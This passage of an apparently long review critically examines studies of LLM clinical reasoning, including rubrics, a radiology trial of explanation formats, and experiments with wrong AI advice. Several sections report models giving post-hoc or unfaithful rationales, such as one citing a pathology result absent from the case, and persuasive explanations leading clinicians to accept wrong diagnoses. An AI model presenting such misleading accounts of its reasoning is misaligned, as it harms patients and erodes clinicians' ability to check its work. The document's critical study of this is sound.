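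The expert noticed that models sometimes treated a past condition as a current one, which a doctor can catch only by checking the record. Wu and colleagues report the errors by model, not by whether the answer was right, so their results can't provide a second estimate of how well flawed reasoning predicts a wrong answer.

### Newer reasoning models

The paper's results for reasoning models are mixed, although its title suggests that reasoning harms performance in general. Wu and colleagues tested eight sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, with and without its built-in thinking mode. When the prompt asked for only the answer, the thinking version scored higher at every size. With 8 billion parameters, for example, it scored 40.0, compared with 33.9 for the non-thinking version. The researchers don't state whether the thinking mode stayed on under that prompt, but the gap suggests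 that it did. Asking the same thinking model for a step-by-step analysis lowered its score to 37.1. So the reasoning that improves the answer may be a different text from the explanation that makes it worse, and clinicians are more likely to see the explanation.

The review by Jiang and colleagues describes several evaluations of recent models. Brodeur and colleagues found that an advanced model matched or exceeded several hundred physicians on text-based triage and on reasoning under uncertainty. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases at successive stages of care. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on, when they tended to settle on one too soon.

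Reasoning models also seem to react too strongly to new evidence. McCoy and colleagues used the Script Concordance Test, in which test-takers rate how much a new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. The models chose the extreme ratings more often than expert panels did, and the neutral rating less often.

A model's omissions may be a bigger problem than its errors. Ismail and colleagues had clinicians write five difficult scenarios with 184 scoring criteria, weighted by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. Visible errors are therefore of limited use as a warning, because a doctor has to think of a missing point herself to notice that it is missing.

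### What the rubrics score

Two papers from 2026 deal with how to score written clinical reasoning. In their review, Jiang and colleagues divide it into six dimensions and look for instruments that measure each. Applied to the embolism case, the dimensions and the remaining gaps look like this:

| Dimension | A question about the embolism case | What existing instruments leave out |
|---|---|---|
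| Problem representation | Does the text sum up the case as sudden breathlessness soon after surgery? | Evidence that raters agree when they score LLM text |
| Differential and management reasoning | Does it compare embolism with the alternatives and choose a suitable test? | What a doctor learns at the bedside |
| Synthesis over time | Does it keep the 2019 clot separate from this morning's symptoms? | Whether a later entry replaces an earlier one |
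| Counterfactual reasoning | Would the diagnosis change if a decisive finding were different? | Long records, and specialties beyond maternal and child health |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Does "?PE" remain a suspicion? | Uncertainty that should change as the record grows |
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons produce the answer? | Anything beyond multiple-choice questions |

The question about "?PE" concerns a common failure, in which models turn "possible" findings into definite ones or make definite findings vague. The review describes a test by Du and colleagues on 1,200 clinical documents, in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time.

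Some of the instruments come from medical schools, such as IDEA, a rubric for the reasoning in students' admission notes. Reported agreement between raters was 0.53 to 0.64 for the original version and 0.84 for a revised one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both results come from notes written by people, and raters may agree less about fluent LLM text in which every conclusion sounds well supported.

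*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) combines ideas from many of these instruments. Raters score each response from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy, quality of the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, handling of uncertainty, safety, and communication. Before reading any output, the people who write a case must list the findings and actions that a good response needs. They also define the errors that would endanger the patient. A response that contains one of these errors receives a separate flag, which high scores elsewhere can't cancel.

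Trace B would lose marks under this rubric for its errors and omissions, but it might not receive the safety flag because it recommends the right scan. Trace A would score well even though the family doctor's letter determined its answer, an influence the rubric can't detect. Jiang and colleagues call their subject "expressed" reasoning and state that a score is not evidence of the model's internal process.

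They haven't yet tested whether raters who use the rubric agree with one another. Even trained examiners reached only fair to good agreement when using ART, an older tool for assessing trainees' reasoning. LLM judges could do the scoring more cheaply, and in one benchmark their scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.68 to 0.87. But a judge that always scored one point higher than the experts would still correlate perfectly with them. Raw agreement is also a poor guide because it includes agreement by chance. The review describes an audit of 21 LLM judges in which raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.

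### "Faithful" to the record

Some papers use "faithful" for reasoning that is accurate and fits the patient's case, which is a form of clinical soundness. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small medical model for "faithful and comprehensive" reasoning. During training, the model earned 10 points for a correct answer, 1 point for setting out its reasoning in the required format, 0.5 if its conclusion referred back to that reasoning, and up to 0.5 for staying on topic and in one language.

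To measure faithfulness, Gu and colleagues had LLM judges count the distinct claims in an explanation that were medically accurate and relevant to the case, a score that a model can raise by writing more. On MedQA, the average rose from 6.38 claims for the original model to 12.95 for Clinical-R1, and accuracy rose from 42% to 53%. The average number of unsupported or invented claims also rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.76.

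Trace A would score well on this measure whether the model relied on the swollen calf or on the letter. The 0.5 points for referring back to the reasoning don't show which it relied on either, because that reasoning could itself be a post-hoc rationalisation. Gu and colleagues did not test whether removing the evidence changed the answer. They acknowledge that people need to check their scores.

The measure is still useful because clinicians benefit from explanations that state the patient's findings correctly and give sound reasons against the alternatives. But a hospital that sees a product described as "faithful" should ask whether the developer compared the explanation with the patient's record or changed the evidence and reran the model.

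### Learning from radiologists' own words

Developers can also try to improve written reasoning by training models on experts thinking aloud. NVIDIA's chest X-ray model learned mostly from finished reports that an LLM had rewritten in that style. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected experts' actual spoken interpretations on a much larger scale. Their dataset contains 103,592 interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries.

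Working in a web browser, the participants described what they saw and how they interpreted it, including their doubts, while dragging the cursor over the part of the image they were considering. Software transcribed their speech and linked each passage to the cursor's position. The typical interpretation took 5.3 minutes and ran to 117 words. Sharma and colleagues call the cursor data "visual attention" but caution that it is not equivalent to eye tracking. It records where a radiologist chose to point, so it may miss a glance that influenced her.

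Between 2 and 36 people read each image, so the researchers could compare experts with one another. When the patient's history or other clinical context was available, 54.9% of interpretations mentioned it. These agreed with the original hospital report more often than the rest (29.4% against 24.9%). But among readers of the same image, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points, and on 26.7% of images the readers who mentioned the context agreed with the report less often. The hospital report is also just one radiologist's reading and may be wrong. Because experts vary this much, a model can resemble one expert's reasoning and differ from another's even when both experts' reasoning is sound.

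Sharma and colleagues report that the radiologists' reasoning was more accurate than that of leading vision-language models and better tied to locations in the image. Training models on the data made them better at identifying disease, describing change over time and expressing uncertainty. Giving a model the cursor data as a hint also helped it find abnormalities it had missed.

These gains in accuracy and likeness to expert reasoning do not show whether the trained model's words describe what produced its answer. A model might write that the base of the left lung looks hazy because it relied on that region, or because radiologists often mention this before diagnosing fluid. The radiologists' own accounts may also be incomplete, since they followed a suggested structure and edited their transcripts before submitting them.

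The multiple readings can be useful even if the explanations aren't faithful. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict from an image alone whether radiologists would disagree with one another or with an AI system. A radiologist could look more carefully at an image when the model predicts disagreement, even if the accompanying rationale contains no visible error.

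## A randomised trial of explanation formats in radiology

A doctor who can spot a flawed rationale doesn't necessarily make better decisions with the rationale than without it. Testing whether it helps requires giving comparable clinicians the same cases with different explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Those who received step-by-step explanations made the most accurate diagnoses. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors catch a model's mistakes, but their figures suggest a different cause.

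### What the radiologists saw

The 20 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles for doctors. Each had about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three saw text that GPT-4 had written about each case, including any mistakes:

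- **Standard output** (24 radiologists): GPT-4 gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis** (30 radiologists): GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought** (23 radiologists): GPT-4 gave one diagnosis and explained it step by step.

Spitzer and colleagues print the example of a 59-year-old woman whose right eye, blind for several years, had become painful and inflamed. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of disease in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The standard output diagnosed metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The differential diagnosis listed metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma. The chain-of-thought output diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six reasons.

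That output gives the diagnosis before the reasons, so despite its name it is a rationale written after the answer. One of the six reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation", a flaw that a careful reader could notice, because the case description includes no pathology result. It mentions only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues measured how prompted explanations from GPT-4, an older model, affected radiologists' decisions. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so the radiologists did not see a reasoning model's chain of thought, either raw or summarised. The trial did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and the paper cites evidence that explanations of this kind often are not.

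The standard output sometimes included reasons too. In the printed example, these were the mass in the eye and the disease elsewhere in the body. Standard outputs averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain of thought and 209 for the differential diagnosis. The trial therefore compares short explanations with long ones at least as much as it compares outputs without reasoning to outputs with it.

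### Diagnostic accuracy

| Group | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the group without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first suggestion, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the standard output group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the differential diagnosis group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The ranges in parentheses are confidence intervals, which show the true differences compatible with the data.

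Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and random assignment makes it less likely that the best radiologists all ended up in one group. But the groups were small, and 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part are missing from the results, mostly because they did not finish. For example, if long explanations led impatient radiologists to quit, those who remained in that group would be unusually careful.

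The article's dates for the experiment, November and December 2025, can't be right, because Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported the same results in March 2025 in *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*.

### Did the explanations help radiologists catch errors?

If the explanations exposed the model's mistakes, radiologists who saw them should have rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues measured adherence, the share of cases in which the radiologist's final diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

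| GPT-4's output | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the standard output, depending on the explanation. So they were no better at rejecting wrong advice when they could read a step-by-step explanation. Only the differential diagnosis group followed wrong advice much more often.

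LMU Munich's announcement, *Medical diagnoses* (2026), claims more than these results support. It says that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors, but this holds only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. It also warns that short answers can foster misplaced confidence, which the figures for the standard output contradict.

The answer counts can be calculated from the percentages and group sizes. GPT-4's chain-of-thought output was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases. The 23 radiologists therefore gave 92 answers in those cases, and 28 of them matched the wrong diagnosis. The standard output was wrong in 5 cases, and 34 of the 120 answers in those cases (28.3%) matched the wrong diagnosis.

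The same calculation for right diagnoses shows where the chain-of-thought group gained its advantage. Its radiologists followed right advice in 340 of 368 answers (92.4%), compared with 320 of 360 (88.9%) in the standard output group. The share of all answers that were right because the radiologist agreed with right advice is:

share of cases with right advice × adherence to right advice

For the chain of thought this is 80% × 92.4% = 73.9%, and for the standard output it is 75% × 88.9% = 66.7%. The 7.2-point difference is the chain-of-thought group's entire advantage over the standard output group, so cases with wrong advice contributed nothing to it.

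Much of the advantage comes from a single case, because the chain-of-thought output was right in 16 cases and the standard output in 15. If the standard output had also been right in 16, and radiologists had followed it at the same rate, 71.1% of their answers would have been right in this way. The difference would have shrunk to 2.8 percentage points, too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance.

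One extra right answer in 20 is also weak evidence that the prompt made GPT-4 more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the prompts, and a second run might have given a different count.

A radiologist who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right diagnosis. The chain-of-thought group rejected wrong advice in 64 of 92 answers. But GPT-4 alone, at 80%, was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so this group must have given fewer than 368 right answers out of 460. It gave 340 of those by agreeing with right advice, so at most 27 of the 64 rejections led to the right diagnosis.

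A radiologist in the chain-of-thought group who copied every diagnosis from GPT-4 would therefore also have scored higher than the group's average. In such a trial, a format can raise accuracy just by making doctors agree with the model more often. The same format could lower accuracy if the model were wrong more often than they are.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

With a chain of thought, radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had judged the advice by its reasoning, they should have followed these diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on adherence, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the explanations worked by enabling critical evaluation.

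The labels for these two figures may be swapped. A separate analysis included only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats, or both wrong in all three. The chain-of-thought group's accuracy in those cases was 94.02%, which is high enough to suggest that the diagnoses and explanations were right. Yet the same percentage is reported as the adherence for wrong explanations. If the labels are swapped, this conflict disappears, and radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly less often when the explanation was wrong. Either way, the difference is only 6 answers out of 184.

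The counts also suggest that the chain-of-thought explanation was wrong in 8 of the 16 cases with a correct diagnosis, compared with 2 of 15 for the standard output. A longer explanation has more room for mistakes. At that error rate, a radiologist who rejected every diagnosis with a flawed chain-of-thought explanation would reject half of the correct ones.

### Why the list of five did badly

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named diagnoses can seem complete, so a radiologist stops looking for others. This is plausible in the example of the woman with melanoma, whose disease wasn't on the list. They cite older psychology research in which people who saw a detailed list of possible causes underestimated what it left out.

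The size of the effect is uncertain because this group's adherence figures don't fit the method the researchers describe. They say they used GPT-4's first suggestion, which was right in 13 cases and wrong in 7. With that split, no whole numbers of answers from 30 radiologists would give both 87.7% and 75.0%. The figures do fit 16 right cases and 4 wrong ones, which is the split if a list counts as right whenever it contains the correct diagnosis. If the researchers also counted agreement with any of the five diagnoses as adherence, this group had five ways to follow wrong advice, compared with one for the other groups.

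The formats were also wrong in different numbers of cases, so the groups weren't always judging the same mistakes. A subtle error, such as naming the right kind of cancer but the wrong origin, is easier to accept than an obvious one. With only four or five wrong cases per format, one or two subtle errors could change the adherence rate considerably.

### Analyses that support the researchers

GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, so Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for it with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After they accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation from GPT-4 was right, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard output, and about 2.8 times as high as with the differential diagnosis. This is their best evidence that the format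 itself has an effect. But the adjustment treats all right diagnoses alike, although a right diagnosis helps a radiologist more in a hard case than in an easy one.

Their analysis of cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or wrong avoids this problem by comparing the groups on the same cases. The differential diagnosis group scored 95.8%, the chain-of-thought group 94.0%, the standard output group 89.6% and the group without AI 77.6%. The chain of thought had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The percentages fit a set of only eight cases, most of them easy, so there was little room for one format to outperform another. The result doesn't rule out a benefit in harder cases.

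The advantage over working without AI persisted in several other analyses. It was 15.1 points (7.0 to 23.2) after adjusting for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and familiarity with medical AI. Among specialists working on cases in their own field, it was 13.0 points. The standard output's advantage in that group was 7.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

The chain of thought's advantage over the standard output is less certain. For general radiologists, it just missed significance (*P* = 0.0504). After adjustment for experience and skills, the article reports a non-significant advantage of 7.0 points. But the same number and confidence interval appear in the comparison with the group without AI, so the figure may be the standard output's advantage over no AI. If so, the chain of thought's advantage over the standard output would be 8.1 points.

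Another analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and for the length of both GPT-4's text and the radiologists' answers. After this adjustment, the chain-of-thought group did 4.6 points better than the group without AI and 2.5 points better than the standard output group. Length is part of what distinguishes a step-by-step explanation from a short one, so adjusting for it may remove some of the real effect.

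Radiologists in the three AI groups found the help about equally useful, so a hospital couldn't have identified the most effective format by asking its radiologists which one they found helpful. Spitzer and colleagues infer from the same finding that the benefit doesn't depend on personal preference.

### Other comparisons with clinicians

Most randomised trials of LLMs with doctors compare those who have access to the model with those who don't. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes two such trials with GPT-4. In the first, 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases, and access to GPT-4 improved their reasoning scores by 2 percentage points (−4 to 8). In the second, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, and access raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes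 a third trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The trial did not show that doctors working with AI did better than the AI alone. None of these trials can separate the effect of the model's reasoning from the effect of its answer.

Myronenko and colleagues came closer with NVIDIA's chest X-ray model. Radiologists saw either a list of predicted abnormalities or the full reasoning with a structured report. Reporting an abnormal X-ray took about 2.5 minutes with AI and about 5.5 minutes without it. But the radiologists could edit the model's report instead of writing their own, which could explain the time saved even if they ignored the reasoning.

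A follow-up for CT scans, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), had two radiologists read ten scans alone and then read the same scans again with the model's reasoning and report. A second reading is likely to be quicker anyway, because the radiologist already knows the scan. The radiologists also never saw the report without the reasoning.

Reasoning that cites outside evidence can increase trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged the answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to 315 cases with and without tools such as literature search. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. When it could use them, it found a guideline that warns adenosine can narrow such patients' airways, and it recommended verapamil instead.

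The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of cases and ranked its final answer first in 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for the version without tools. The versions often gave different answers, so the physicians may have been responding to better medical content as much as to the visible evidence. They also ranked some wrong answers first. Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning changed the physicians' own decisions.

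### Persuasive rationales and citations

Two other studies examined how clinicians respond when they find the supporting text convincing. In the first, Song and colleagues had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases using suggestions and rationales from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting an incorrect one.

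In one case, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the lining of the lung, but the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Readers with more expertise accepted wrong suggestions less often. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment on skin disease, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

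Song and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion. Convincing rationales may be easier for a model to generate when a mistake is medically close to the truth, and readers might have accepted such a mistake without any rationale.

The second study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested citations instead of reasoning. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an LLM system's answer with links to its sources, judged whether any source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

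Because the physicians answered before they saw the advice, Chanda and colleagues could tell when it changed someone's mind. The radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues saw the advice from the start, so their adherence to right diagnoses includes cases they would have solved alone. Chanda and colleagues used two measures that leave out such agreement:

- **Relative AI reliance:** the share of cases in which a physician switched to the AI's answer, among those where the physician was first wrong and the AI was right.
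- **Relative self-reliance:** the share of cases in which a physician kept the original answer, among those where the physician was first right and the AI was wrong.

Both would be 100% if reliance were fully appropriate. They were 64.3% and 64.6%, but varied greatly with whether physicians thought the citations supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they saw support, compared with 34.0% if they saw none. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of the 23 where they did.

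These numbers are small, and the physicians' judgements of the citations weren't independent of their opinion of the answer. A physician who already doubted her own diagnosis might have been more likely to see support for a different one. To measure the effect of the citations themselves, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer to two randomly chosen groups, one with the citations and one without.

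## Experiments in which the advice or its explanation is wrong

To test whether an explanation protects people from wrong advice or persuades them to accept it, researchers have to give them wrong advice with different explanations. A dermatology experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 did this. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations often raised lay people's confidence in wrong answers, while trained clinicians resisted more. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the study with the same main figures.

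### Written explanations of wrong skin diagnoses

In the first part, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier had diagnosed 10 of the 12 correctly. The researchers chose the photographs so that every participant would see two of its real errors.

Participants saw one of four formats: the diagnosis with a confidence figure, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. GPT-4V explained the diagnosis the classifier had already made, so when the classifier was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong diagnosis.

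The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their decisions without AI:

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Written explanations did more harm than the diagnosis alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.035).

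In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the claim that one half of the mole did not match the other, a real criterion for melanoma. Xu, Hu and colleagues reported that its explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A lay reader is unlikely to notice when a cited criterion is a poor match for the image.

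Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among low-quality explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### How average accuracy can hide the harm

An invented doctor diagnoses 100 patients with a tool that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Before she sees its advice, she is right about 60 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so her accuracy alone is 70%. The table compares her final decisions when the tool gives plain advice and when it adds a persuasive explanation:

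| | Plain advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Follows wrong advice | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Keeps her own right answer against wrong advice | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 81% |

The explanation raises her accuracy by four points and her adherence from 74 cases to 89, but it also more than doubles the number of the tool's errors that she accepts. Two measures from Chanda and colleagues' study of citations show the benefit and the harm separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrects when the tool is right, and it rises from 8 of 20 to 16 of 20. Relative self-reliance, the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the tool is wrong, falls from 9 of 10 to 5 of 10.

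The remaining errors are also harder to catch. Suppose a second doctor reviews every case where she disagrees with the tool. With plain advice she makes 23 errors, and the second doctor sees 17 of them. With the explanation she makes 19, but 13 match the tool's advice, so the second doctor sees only 6. Unreviewed errors rise from 6 to 13, so more errors reach patients even though her average accuracy improves.

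Whether an explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. If it adds *g* percentage points when the advice is right and costs *l* points when the advice is wrong, it raises the average when:

accuracy of the tool > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

For the invented doctor, *g* is 10 and *l* is 20, so the threshold is 67%. For lay people in the dermatology experiment, compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong, which gives a threshold of about 58%. Few hospitals would buy a tool less accurate than that, so a trial that reports only average accuracy will tend to favour the most persuasive format. The average also counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole.

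### Physicians who received deliberately flawed advice

A model's natural errors tend to occur in hard cases, which doctors might get wrong anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, so that one group of doctors gets right advice and another gets wrong advice about the same patient. But a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one.

In an early test of explanations, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported that recommendations from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. According to *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

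*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, dates from May 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate LLM output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

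Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, and the cases with and without errors were equally hard, the second group's accuracy in the flawed cases was only about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

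The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level they reached without AI. Neither study is described as giving the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, so neither isolates the explanation's effect.

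Harm from AI errors can look much rarer when the tool is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in just 120 readings, so this harm occurred in 10% of the readings where it could have misled the pathologist. A hospital needs both figures, because the first depends heavily on the tool's accuracy, while the second better reflects how well pathologists resist its errors.

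### How much expertise protects

In the second part of the dermatology experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to it.

The difficulty of the task weakens this conclusion. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had few chances to turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses. If physicians were as accurate on those images as on the rest, there were only about 44 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong, or 11 for each format. Accuracy also would not have fallen when a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis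 with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The universities describe the result differently. MIT IMES writes that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, gives the safer account, that the effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison group than lay people. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were correct only when the AI was. This fits the idea that expertise helps, but the label also covers students who would have missed the images the AI got wrong even without seeing its advice. That may partly explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

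A mammography experiment provides stronger evidence, because the radiologists were accurate enough for wrong advice to make them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues ran with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a BI-RADS score for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

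| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have seen the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct score less than half the time. They might resist wrong suggestions better in practice, because they would probably soon lose confidence in a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

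The clinicians who gain most from good advice may also be the most vulnerable to bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 28 physicians in China at four levels of experience, from recent residency graduates to consultants in blood diseases. Each physician diagnosed five real cases alone, then again after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading its analysis and step-by-step reasoning, presumably in summarised form.

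The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When o1's list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians unsurprisingly often failed to improve. Some did worse, which is more worrying because it means they gave up better answers of their own. Everyone saw the steps in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of a third attempt.

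*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. Experts can check more claims from memory, but they lose some of that advantage when the explanation concerns a rare disease or a feature they can't see clearly.

### Trust, confidence, adherence, accuracy and time

Studies of explanations often report several outcomes together, although an explanation can improve one and worsen another. Stated trust is the weakest evidence of benefit because it can rise even when an explanation contains no useful information. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' stated trust in an LLM's answers, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

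Confidence here means clinicians' confidence in their own decisions, not in the tool. In the dermatology experiment, physicians' confidence rose significantly only when they saw heat maps or written explanations. But their accuracy rose most with the diagnosis alone, by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 points with written explanations. The difference between these two formats could be due to chance. Similarly, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues) summarises earlier evidence that AI improves dermatologists' accuracy, while explanations further increase their confidence and trust.

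Written explanations improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and therefore thought harder. But almost all the physicians did badly without AI, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with their confidence. For lay people, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

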